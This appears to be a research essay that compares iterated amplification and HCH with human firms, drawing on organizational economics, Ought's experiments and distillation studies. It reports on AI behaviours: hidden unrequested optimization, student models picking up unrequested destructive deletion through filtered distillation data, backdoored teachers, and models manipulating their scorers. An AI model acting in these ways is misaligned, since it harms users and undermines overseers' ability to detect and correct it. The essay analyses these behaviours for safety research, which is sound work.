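Taken literally, Dai's claim is wrong. These models all assume a common objective and still produce delays, mistakes and layers of management. Casson (1994), in *Why are Firms Hierarchical?*, also connects hierarchy to the cost of communication and the volatility of a firm's surroundings, which bears directly on Dai's argument that large hierarchical firms would be puzzling if everyone had the same interests. His claim fits other branches of the subject better, such as theories of contracts and ownership.

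Wentworth also argued that prices would be useful even in a group with a single goal, because people can learn from them what something costs others. He saw a gap in economic theory here, since economists usually explain the need for prices using agents with different goals. Another participant in the debate offered an example from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another to be honest, but they still spent hours each week negotiating which activities to allow. The negotiations mostly stopped after they agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they paid the house a dollar for each "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease.

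The example shows that honest people can waste a lot of time working out how much their actions inconvenience each other. But each housemate presumably cared more about their own outings than about anyone else's, so they did not fully share a goal.

Dai's other point, that labour in HCH is free, is more convincing. It removes much of the problem in the models, where Radner's clerks, Garicano's experts and the readers of Bolton and Dewatripont's reports are expensive mainly because their time is. In the truck example, a third clerk who read both reports would recover everything the other two lose, and HCH can add that clerk for free.

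But the third clerk can do this only because one person can take in both reports. If the right decision depended on details scattered through ten thousand reports, no copy could read them all, however many copies there were. Some copies would have to summarize the reports for others without knowing which details mattered. The remaining limit is therefore each worker's capacity. It applies in HCH as well as in firms, unless people can summarize the parts of the question without losing important details.

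### Williamson's loss of control

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson used this kind of loss to explain how large a firm can grow. He defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. A firm with *n* levels has *n* − 1 handovers between top and bottom, so if the same fraction survives each handover, the firm carries out *a*ⁿ⁻¹ of what the top intends. With *a* = 0.9, that is 66% for a firm of five levels and 39% for a firm of ten.

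Williamson attributed control loss to both noise and self-interest, but noise is enough on its own. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his argument that control loss will occur even if subordinates have exactly the same objectives as their superiors, and will be worse if they do not. His first reason was that messages change as people pass them on. His second was that one person can absorb only so much, so a manager at the top of a larger firm has to trade detail for breadth.

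Evidence for the first reason comes from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one case, eighteen people redrew an owl in turn, each working from the previous drawing, and the result was a recognizable cat. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. Participants had no reason to distort anything, and they often believed they had left out only unimportant details.

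A tree of copies could avoid some of this. Bartlett's participants had to reproduce the material from memory, while a worker in HCH can forward a text exactly or pass a pointer to it. Copies also share a vocabulary, which should raise *a* whenever they have to explain something in their own words. Raising *a* from 0.9 to 0.99 would increase the share of the original intention preserved by a ten-level tree from 39% to 91%. Nobody has measured *a* for copies of one person, so the formula shows how sensitive a deep tree would be to *a* but does not predict how well the tree would work.

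The formula also assumes that nobody lower down corrects a message that someone higher up has garbled. This is plausible for a clerk who cannot check a wrong instruction, but less plausible for a worker who can look up the original question.

Williamson's argument about the size of firms also depends on wages. In his model, each manager has *s* subordinates, each added level multiplies the effective work per worker by *a*, and a firm with *n* levels has output proportional to (*as*)ⁿ⁻¹. With *s* = 10 and *a* = 0.9, a firm with five levels has 10,000 production workers who do the effective work of 6,561. A sixth level raises this to 100,000 workers who do the work of 59,049. Output rises ninefold but the number of people to pay rises about tenfold, so at some point another level costs more than it earns. HCH pays no wages, so this limit on size disappears if *as* is greater than 1.

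Even a huge HCH might give bad answers. How much control loss harms it depends on whether partial work on the task is still useful. A steelmaker that loses a third of its intended output can sell the rest, but a proof with a third of its steps missing may be worthless.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated how control changes over time when nobody cheats or shirks. A boss gives orders and asks for information, a perfectly obedient worker answers honestly, and random noise garbles every message. In eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, control suddenly collapsed and never recovered. It also collapsed in the other two when they were run for longer.

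This result depends heavily on the assumption that a boss with a slightly wrong picture gets disproportionately worse answers. In their first version of the model, the quality of the worker's answers was proportional to the quality of the boss's requests, and control varied but did not collapse. It collapsed only after they raised the quality of the requests to the power 1.2. They justify this change with experiments on human memory, but those experiments do not give the figure 1.2. They also say that the model proves nothing and only makes their conjecture plausible. The collapse needs a boss and a worker who keep relying on each other's earlier messages, whereas workers in basic HCH exchange one question and one answer.

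Other economists have used "loss of control" for a problem that does come from self-interest. In the model of Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz (1978), whether management layers limit a firm's size depends on how the firm supervises its employees. Loss of control can limit the firm if employees know when someone is monitoring them, but the number of layers sets no limit if they don't know. This kind of loss would disappear if people worked just as hard unobserved, but Bartlett's kind would remain.

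Williamson himself later described four reasons why large firms do worse, which Canbäck, Samouel and Price, in *Strategy and Structure in Interaction*, tested on 784 large American manufacturers:

- Employees who cannot see the purpose of their work become less committed to it.
- Senior managers become insulated from everyone else and pursue their own benefit.
- Large firms find it hard to reward merit, so they reward tenure and position.
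- Messages become distorted between layers because no single manager can understand everything.

The first three mostly concern motivation or private interest. The fourth, distortion, would remain among cooperative copies. Canbäck and colleagues found that all four were associated with worse performance (p < 0.01). This is useful evidence that distortion matters in firms even after accounting for the other three. But they compared firms at a single date, 1998, and used indirect measures, so they could not show that distortion caused the worse performance.

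Firms also have remedies for control loss that a tree of copies may lack. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates firms with three to eleven levels to assess mentoring, stronger ties between superiors and subordinates, and a second parallel hierarchy. The first two require people to work together for a long time, which nobody in HCH does.

### Relay programming

Ought came closest to testing a human-staffed tree directly. Its best-known experiment was relay programming, which ran from September to November 2018. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, had suggested the game after reading Christiano's posts. Each player had ten minutes on a programming problem before handing it to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. Players left notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical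 puzzles solved by writing programs, and would have taken one of the players 20 to 90 minutes alone.

A total of 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them altogether, and solved four.

This result is poor, but less decisive than it sounds. The relays averaged 72 minutes of work per problem, which would often be enough for one person working alone, so they were probably much less efficient. But players spread their time unevenly across the problems. In 15 of the 40, no more than five people took part, so those relays had at most 50 minutes, and many of them may have stopped too soon. Ought did not run a proper comparison with people working alone and said only that relay with inexperienced players was "probably less efficient".

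Individual relays show more clearly what went wrong. In the longest, 41 players made substantial progress on a problem about numbers whose neighbouring digits differ by one. But one line of the code contained a mistake that was still there when the last player finished, because nobody could read and understand enough of the program in ten minutes to find it. The credit problem therefore remains even among honest participants, who may all want to know which step is wrong and still be unable to tell.

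One player described opening a ten-page document that took the entire ten-minute turn to read. That player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear, self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Players also began to develop conventions without instruction. They struck through abandoned ideas, labeled their notes with square brackets, and sometimes spent a whole turn tidying up for whoever came next.

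Wentworth thought the experiment confirmed that people cannot divide problems well. A participant had told him that progress mostly did not accumulate, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Ought's account is more mixed. In three attempts at one problem, players quickly built on each other's work and reached the correct answer.

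Shah was optimistic about amplification but had also expected the relays to struggle. Before anyone had played, he predicted that dividing one problem into ten-minute turns would make it more than 50 times slower, requiring over 250 hours of work and 1,500 players. The problem asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. He thought it might never be solved unless one player was expert enough to do it alone in ten minutes. He was more optimistic about a 45-minute problem, but thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four and find the answer independently. He admitted that he was not properly imagining the clever strategies players might develop, though he expected those to take a long time to develop.

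Shah's prediction that short relays would perform poorly was largely right. Because he expected this while holding his view of HCH, the result is at most weak evidence against that view. He and Wentworth disagree about what would happen with practised protocols, more time per person and far more people, and the relay tested none of these.

### Judging one step at a time

In the relay, people worked one after another, and each could see the whole problem. Ought (2018) built its web app to find out how people divide work when they aren't required to use questions and subquestions. A second app, Mosaic, required workers to use a tree of questions and subquestions and showed each worker only their own part of it, which is much closer to HCH.

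Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that dividing any interesting task required extremely large trees, which proved hard to finish. Ought therefore switched from having people produce answers to having them evaluate answers, which is often easier. In the new experiments, a judge decided which of two experts was right about a music review. The judge could read only 650 characters and ask at most six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who also chose between two experts' answers.

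These trees grew too large as well. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a decision at the top of the tree. Ought had hoped good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but it concluded that a few people needed to work on strategies intensively. This conclusion supports Shah's emphasis on preparing a protocol in advance. Ought also found that skilled and well-trained participants still misread questions and texts.

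One of the two experts in each experiment deliberately tried to mislead the judge, so the participants did not share a goal. The judges' honest mistakes are relevant to cooperative trees, but the difficulty of catching a liar is not.

Ought's most detailed results (2020) come from a simpler version, in which experts read Roger Ebert's film reviews and made claims about them that were either very likely true or very likely false. For each claim, one expert built a small tree of supporting claims and quotations, and another added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of this argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

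Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With the full trees, and with settings chosen afterwards to avoid false acceptances, the system classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. It accepted only one of 25 false claims, but also only 10 of 24 true ones. Sah and Stiglitz's model predicts this pattern for a hierarchy. Ought did not measure how often individual steps of a sound argument pass, but if each had an independent 80% chance, a four-step argument would pass only 41% of the time. A system that requires unanimous approval can therefore reject good arguments even when each judge is fairly reliable.

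The 69% accuracy also depends on how the judges' estimates are combined, since two other methods gave 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought could not show that deeper trees did better than shallow ones.

Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats". He meant immature people in their twenties, which was clear from the whole review but not from any short quotation. The judges' motives were irrelevant. Even a copy of Ebert, shown only those quotations and with no memory of the film, might have made the same mistake.

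### What the experiments can and cannot say about copies

Ought's participants differed in skill, had little practice together and had not agreed on a protocol. Hugh's copies would be equally skilled, and Hugh could prepare as much as he liked beforehand. Ought's trees and chains were also tiny compared with HCH. Shah recalled, but wasn't certain, that Ought had deliberately chosen especially hard cases, which would make failure less informative than success.

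The experience of the player who described the ten-page document suggests that handovers would lose time even between copies of the same person. He said that the relay felt like returning to one of his own projects after a break. If he had not written down what he had tried and what to do next, he had to spend time working it out again, even though he had the same goals and vocabulary as his earlier self. This is one person's impression, but returning to one's own work is the only handover between near-copies that people can experience.

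The experiments provide even less evidence about a trained system, because no model learned from the participants' answers. They therefore didn't test whether training would preserve a good protocol or how a model's mistakes would differ from a person's. They can show that particular people fail when they divide work in a particular way and have limited time. That gives someone designing a trained system with the same division reason to worry, but the designer still needs to test the division with the model.

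The findings sort as follows. The last column assumes that the copies care about the answer more than about their own comfort.

| Finding | Cause | Does it survive among identical cooperative people? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees shirk unless someone monitors them | Private interests | No |
| People claim credit and shift blame | Rivalry for rewards | No, but honest difficulty in finding the faulty step survives |
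| Groups choose inconsistently (Arrow) | Different preferences | No |
| Separate decisions clash (Marschak and Radner) | Each person knows only part | Yes, unless one person can read everything relevant |
| Combining information takes time (Radner) | Limited reading speed | Yes, but the delay is harmless in HCH |
| Specialists' reports take time to read (Bolton and Dewatripont) | Limited time, gains from practice | The reading cost survives, while most gains from practice disappear |
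| Experts handle the hard problems (Garicano) | Unequal knowledge | No, and the benefit disappears too |
| Reviewers accept bad projects or reject good ones (Sah and Stiglitz) | Fallible judgement | Yes, and copies may err together |
| Layers weaken control because employees shirk (Calvo and Wellisz) | Private interests | No |
| Layers weaken control because messages change (Williamson) | Noise and limited capacity | Yes, though exact copying of text and a shared vocabulary should reduce it |
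| Relay players run out of time to understand earlier work | Short turns, poor notes | Probably, though an agreed protocol should help |
| Judges who see one step miss what the whole text makes clear (Ought) | Missing context | Yes |

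## How does a learned worker differ from a person who makes mistakes?

The participants in Ought's experiments made mistakes familiar to any manager. In a trained system, a model replaces the person and adds distillation errors to any human mistakes it has learned to copy. The kind of distillation errors it makes matters more than how often it makes them.

Suppose two models each give a different answer from the amplified system they copy on one question in a thousand. The first makes random slips in arithmetic. The second copies perfectly except on questions about deleting records, where it always recommends deletion. Both get the same score on a test of randomly chosen questions. But another worker can catch the first model's slips by redoing the sums. Asking another copy of the second model will not help, because every copy gives the same bad advice about deleting records.

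Accuracy is a poor guide to how closely a learned worker matches the person it copies. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that a student (the model that learns) can be very accurate without agreeing closely with its teacher (the model or system it copies). For example, if teacher and student each answer 90% of questions correctly, they could get entirely different questions wrong and so agree on only 80% of all the questions.

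### Three kinds of inexact copy

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) asks how fast a copy loses the original's good intentions as it becomes less exact. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also published the text, with Christiano's replies inserted.

Yudkowsky accepts that an exact copy of a decent person is as decent as that person, and he was willing to trust a few people he named, including Christiano, with enormous power. He finds exact copying the most interesting part of Christiano's idea because it avoids a difficulty he calls "X-and-only-X". Suppose trainers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can test whether it solves cubes and reward it for using few moves, which covers X, but they can't so easily check that it does only X. In Yudkowsky's example, the program also manipulates the computer's memory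 to send mobile-phone signals, and it still passes every test of cube-solving. An exact copy of an honest programmer would not add a hidden transmitter, because the programmer would not.

Once the copy is inexact, everything depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky considers three possibilities.

The copy's text may differ from the person's in very few places, but those differences could change what the text does. Changing one character in a ten-thousand-character program can turn "less than" into "greater than", even though the two programs are still 99.99% identical. Yudkowsky expects this kind of similarity to quickly stop guaranteeing that the copy has no hidden extras if something clever is choosing the changes.

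The copy may instead behave exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, keeping his intentions but losing a little of his ability. Yudkowsky thinks such a copy would be quite safe from hidden transmitters if this is the only difference and the trainers know it.

Finally, examiners may simply be unable to tell the copy from a person. The copy could still differ from a person in a harmful way that they cannot detect, so the guarantee no longer holds.

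People who apply the experience of firms to trained systems usually assume, often without saying so, that the learned worker is a slightly duller copy of the person it imitates. Firms know how to manage a well-meaning employee who is a bit slow. But no standard training method aims to produce that kind of copy. Supervised learning scores a model on how well it predicts the text of the person's answers, and training a model to satisfy a human judge is closer to rewarding it for passing as human. Either method might still produce a slightly duller copy, but the training score would not be enough to tell whether it had.

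Trainers cannot easily avoid these differences by making the learned worker an exact copy of a person. Yudkowsky argues that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Building a Go program that beats Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century player, is easier than building one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. A person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could copy a person exactly would therefore have to be more capable than the person, and someone would first have to make that AI safe. Christiano agreed that, for this reason, nobody could rely on perfect imitation.

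### Yudkowsky's conditions

Yudkowsky then asked what would have to be true for imperfect copies to be good enough. He lets *D* stand for the degree of imperfection that a scheme allows. A D-imitation is a copy of a person with that much imperfection. A DD-imitation is an equally imperfect copy of an amplified system whose members are themselves D-imitations, which is roughly what iterated amplification produces after the first round. He said he would take a practical interest in the method if he believed all of the following:

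1. Developers can build an AI able to learn both kinds of copy before some other AI causes a catastrophe.
2. Both kinds of copy reliably keep the goodness of the people they imitate.
3. Together the copies are capable enough to do something that decisively reduces the danger from AI, and the good intentions of the parts control what the whole does. Copies of the amplified system keep this property.
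4. Trainers can either trust one powerful AI to do the imitating or extract faithful copies from many AIs they do not trust. The second option must need only about a hundred vetted people and must slow the work about twentyfold, since a millionfold slowdown would be hopeless.

The third condition would be a problem even for HCH. Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass messages among themselves without anyone seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who follows written rules for answering in Chinese without understanding a word. Good people operating the parts of a computer do not make the program it runs good, and copying those people perfectly does not change this. The second condition concerns only the trained system, because HCH has no imperfections.

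The fourth arose from Christiano's earlier suggestion to train a million different predictors of human behaviour and throw out the unfaithful ones. Yudkowsky estimated that this would take about 14 million comparisons with a real person, each needing the person to think for a day. So many would be needed because a bad predictor might give each of its false messages only a one-in-a-million chance, so each comparison would yield almost no evidence. Christiano guessed that a good method would need only a small fixed number of comparisons per bad predictor, but he had become pessimistic about very large collections of predictors anyway. He was also less willing than Yudkowsky to accept a slowdown, since he thought that even a tenfold one would almost certainly doom the project.

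### Christiano's reply

Christiano expected his copies to "mess up all over the place". He wanted workers that might make many mistakes but would do no harmful optimization, meaning that nothing inside them would search for ways to bring about a result nobody asked for. A clerk who files well but picks out and destroys the complaints about himself is a different sort of problem from one who merely misfiles a tenth of the letters, even if the first clerk destroys only one letter in a thousand.

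He proposed two ways of getting such workers. The first, which he calls informed oversight, is to have a stronger system examine what a weaker model does. The stronger system can also partly see how the model arrived at it, perhaps because the model shares its weights with a second model that produces explanations. In the Rubik's Cube case, the overseer should notice that part of the program has nothing to do with cubes. The second is to improve the model's worst behaviour as well as its average behaviour. Trainers would look for situations in which the model is especially likely to act badly, try to prove that it never will, or try to understand its internals well enough to see why it won't.

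The overseer must be more capable than the model being trained. In iterated amplification, the overseer is a person who can call the previous model many times, so it is more capable only if a group of limited workers can outperform one of them. Evidence from human organizations therefore bears on safety as well as capability. If Wentworth is right that people divide problems badly, the group will be a poor overseer and will miss harmful errors, which the next model will then learn. The overseer also includes the previous model, so each round has to be safe before the next can be. Christiano said he hoped to get the smarter overseer "by induction + amplification".

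This answers one form of the objection, since a method that tolerates clumsy workers does not need perfect copies. It does not show that imperfect copies would be safe. Their safety depends on oversight and worst-case training, which Christiano called hard problems. He said that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. Shah, who summarized the exchange at the time, was somewhat hopeful about oversight if researchers could develop good tools for seeing inside models, but much less hopeful if it required formal verification.

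A commenter accused Christiano of ignoring principal-agent problems, which create pressure to misbehave even among ordinary people. Christiano replied that removing such pressure was his goal and that he had not claimed to have achieved it. He also thought the comparison with employees was misleading, because human employees evolved to look after themselves. But he conceded that three sources of pressure remain. People may deliberately run powerful searches to keep up with competitors, and then fail to control them. Ideas may spread through the group because they are good at spreading, the mechanism Wentworth later described with his persuasive messages. And a person's own behaviour may sometimes include harmful scheming. All of these could occur in HCH, so even perfect distillation would not remove them.

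Other commenters thought the copies might not need to fully preserve human goodness if they were "corrigible", meaning that they help people notice and correct the copies' faults. Christiano compared this to breeding an animal for docility, which is much easier than breeding it to care about some complicated goal. One commenter thought the key question was whether corrigibility has a broad basin, meaning that a nearly corrigible model tends to become more so. If it does, small distillation errors would tend to shrink over many rounds; otherwise, corrigibility could gradually wear away. Nobody in the discussion had evidence either way.

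### Mistakes that models share

Calls to a trained model lack the variety that helps colleagues in a firm catch one another's mistakes. Measurements suggest that even models from different companies have less of this variety than one might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Random choice among the wrong options would produce a match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time on average. In a larger set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture matched more often. The mistakes of accurate models were also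 more alike than those of inaccurate models, even across companies.

These figures do not show that models are more alike than people, because Kim and colleagues did not give the questions to people. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people who fall for them would also match more than a third of the time. In an experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people on creative tasks, and found that the models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

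Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a stricter measure. Two models that are usually right will agree a lot for that reason alone, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect from their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, their similarity is (75 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3), or about 0.28. A score of zero means they agree no more than independent models would. The full version of the measure also accounts for how much probability each model gives to each option.

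Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. This study and the one by Kim and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how far the trend has continued.

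Similarity between worker and reviewer also distorts review. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' actual accuracy (the correlations then ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). For example, one judge marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger model from another family as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%. This is probably because a judge that has only its own knowledge to go on will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

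All of this concerns different models, but in a trained system every call goes to the same one, and asking it to vary its answers may not help much. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and others showing that a single model writes less varied programs than those in its training data, and that raising the randomness of its output does not fix this.

HCH partly shares this weakness, because Hugh's copies all have his blind spots. But Hugh may know some of those blind spots from long experience and can warn his copies about them. He has no such experience of the errors that training adds.

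Lack of variety may affect learning too. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger model improved most on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes, apparently because the weaker one's answers contained information the stronger one lacked. In iterated amplification, most of the teacher consists of calls to the student's predecessor, which can provide little information the student lacks, so the improvement has to come from the person or from dividing up the work.

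### Unfamiliar questions and earlier mistakes

People generally get better at a simple task with practice, though someone who has made several mistakes in a row may get flustered. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that many language models got worse as they repeated a simple task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had the list and instructions, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge.

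Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% would have had an 86% chance. Accuracy fell as the task went on. To test whether the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it caused this, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record had no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even for the larger models.

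Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because these models have learned to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards success at the task, or because they no longer have access to their earlier reasoning and so start each turn afresh.

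Ought's relay players lost time because each had to begin without the previous player's memory. But a model of the kind that Sinha and colleagues tested first can benefit from losing its memory, since deleting the earlier turns reduced the effect of its earlier mistakes. A tree that gives every question to a fresh call might therefore suit such a model better than it suits people. The benefit is only partial, because a worker that combines the answers to its subquestions still sees those answers, including the wrong ones. Sinha and colleagues altered a model's own past answers in one long conversation, so it is not yet known whether wrong answers to subquestions would have the same influence.

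They say their results describe current models and might change with further training. The task is artificial, though they found the same problem in more realistic tests of AI agents. They did not test people, so the contrast with human practice relies on general experience.

Unfamiliar questions raise a more serious worry, because a model learns from examples and a tree may send it subquestions unlike any of them. A tired accountant who meets an unfamiliar tax form is still trying to fill it in correctly. Yudkowsky doubts, by analogy with evolution, that one can assume the same of a trained model. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for spreading their genes, yet it produced people with hundreds of other goals and no explicit wish to spread genes. A model rewarded in training only for good answers might likewise acquire some other aim that produces good answers on the training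 questions but not on new ones.

Christiano answered that evolution made no effort to prevent this. Trainers can create situations in which the intended goal and the likely substitutes lead to different actions, or in which the model appears to be unobserved. They can also use an overseer nearly as capable as the model, which evolution never had. The comparison with evolution is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but trainers might still fail to think of the right situations.

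### Traits that pass unnoticed through distillation

A firm that doesn't want new staff to pick up a former manager's bad habits can cross out the objectionable parts of his manuals. This may not work with models, because a student model can acquire a teacher model's traits from data unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give the teacher an instruction saying that it loves cats, have it continue lists of random numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers. A student trained on these lists, without ever seeing the instruction, becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

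*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) states the theory behind this, which applies when teacher and student started out as the same model. A small enough training step on any of the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

The trait can be harmful. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher model on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. The teacher then produced 400 examples of safe work, such as reading files and writing reports. The researchers removed every example that named a destructive tool or contained a word from a long list that included "delete", "purge" and "wipe". They trained a student model on the rest and gave it 100 new tasks in which deletion was possible but nobody had asked for it. The student chose a destructive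 action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the same model without the training. In a version where the actions took effect, 33.9% of the student's attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the model without the training.

These comparisons probably exaggerate how much of the teacher's bias came through. The 1.2% figure is for a model with no extra training, and Dang and colleagues prefer to compare the student with a student whose teacher had learned the same tasks using reversible actions. The results also varied widely, with destructive rates from 8.8% to 59.8% across three repetitions of the same training. This makes it harder to manage learned workers as a firm manages staff, because one successful trial is weak evidence about the next model from the same process.

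Neither the word filter nor a second model that audited the examples one by one prevented the transfer. The filter itself may have left a clue, because it removed between 155 and 336 of the teacher's 400 examples but hardly any from the comparison teachers. An auditor that reads one example at a time cannot detect what is missing from the collection.

Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. Most of the experiments use LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and training a small adjustment to them. Nief and colleagues varied the size of this adjustment and found that the effect was strongest at intermediate sizes and disappeared when training could change all the weights. The effect also depended on the wording of the instructions. One student was trained on number lists under an instruction that began by naming it as Qwen. It later mentioned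 wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when given the same instruction and in 12.9% without it, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, but a test without a particular instruction would miss a trait that appears only under that instruction.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that subliminal learning is usually absent when training can change all the weights freely. They produced it by adding a penalty on large weight changes, so LoRA is one of several ways to cause it. They also found that more data made the effect stronger. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) similarly found that larger datasets can reveal traits too faint to notice in small ones. These findings matter for iterated amplification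 because it needs a great deal of data in every round.

Iterated amplification also meets the main condition of the theory of subliminal learning, since successive models have a common origin. In the usual form of the method, a new model starts from the last one's weights, so it already has the old traits without any hidden channel. The experiments matter more if a trainer suspects that the tenth model has gone wrong and tries to fix it by training the original model on the tenth model's answers, with everything suspicious removed. Subliminal learning suggests that this might bring back some of the fault. No one has established how a trait fares over many rounds, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists this among the open questions. Using a different model as the student should help, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites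 evidence that traits can cross between different models if the training questions are varied enough.

Distillation can also lose traits. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teacher models with a backdoor that made them refuse almost every question containing a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written answers picked up broad abilities but little of this refusal behaviour. Students trained on the teachers' full probabilities for each word could pick up considerably more of it.

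That is reassuring if the rare behaviour is a backdoor, but a careful person's safeguards can also be rare and conditional. Suppose Hugh answers most questions directly, but insists on a second opinion for the one in ten thousand where he sees that an answer could get someone killed. If that habit transfers as badly as the refusals did, the distilled model will seem just like Hugh until it gets one of those questions and answers it without a second opinion.

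### Do learned workers copy bad human habits?

People in groups tend to go along with the majority, and Wentworth worried that they also leave out evidence against their own conclusions. If training by imitation works well, it should reproduce such habits. If Hugh leaves out an inconvenient fact in 30% of his answers, a model that faithfully copies his answers will do the same in about 30% of its own. The amplified system can do better if other calls look for missing facts before the answer goes into the training data. The model will then copy the improved answers.

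With reinforcement learning, how often the model leaves out inconvenient facts depends on which answers score well. If the evaluator finds one-sided answers more convincing, training will push the model to omit such facts more often than Hugh did, even without human examples to copy. If the evaluator has help finding omissions and marks answers down for them, the habit should become rarer. Reinforcement learning therefore also needs a strong overseer.

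There is little direct evidence. Goel and colleagues compare their AI judges with human recruiters, who prefer candidates with skills like their own. They also mention that AI judges favour long answers or answers in certain positions, as human judges sometimes do. These similarities do not prove that the models learned the habits from people. A model may favour similar models only because it shares their mistakes, whereas a recruiter may also have social reasons.

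Conformity is even harder to find in these results. It means changing one's answer after seeing what others think, and two models that make the same mistake separately have not done that. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues comes closer, because the models did worse after seeing wrong answers. But those answers were presented as the model's own answers to earlier questions, and no group was putting pressure on it. Their results give some reason to hope that reinforcement learning can make a model less influenced by its earlier answers. But Wu and colleagues found that a single model's answers were more alike after reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a worker might resist a wrong answer it is shown and still give much the same answer each time it is consulted.

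Reinforcement learning also changes which lessons from firms are relevant, because it may bring back the principal-agent problem, which largely disappears among Hugh's copies. A model that training has rewarded for approval may behave much like an employee whose bonus depends on his appraisal, and who therefore benefits from looking competent whether or not he is. Yudkowsky thought that a model much more capable than the people who score it would by default learn to manipulate them into giving high scores.

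## How do errors build up, and can duplication and review stop them?

A mistake by a trained model working in the tree can spoil the tree's answer, and if that answer becomes a training example, the next model may learn the mistake too. Firms have long experience with mistakes that spoil the work at hand, but almost none with mistakes passed on through training data.

### Within one tree and across training rounds

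Suppose a worker calls the model ten times, each call fails 1% of the time, and any failure makes the worker's answer wrong. If the failures are independent, all ten calls succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. The answer is therefore wrong 9.6% of the time, even if the worker makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the trainers use such answers to train the next model. Let *e* be the share of questions on which the current model departs from what exact copying would have given, *b* the number of calls behind each answer, and *d* the share of questions on which distillation adds a new error. The next model's share of errors, *e*′, is then at most

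*e*′ = *d* + *b*·*e*.

If *d* = 0.01% and *b* = 10, the first model errs on 0.01% of questions, because it copies only the unaided person. The bound on the error rate is 0.11% for the second model, 1.11% for the third and 11.11% for the fourth. For the fifth, it exceeds 100% and is no longer informative.

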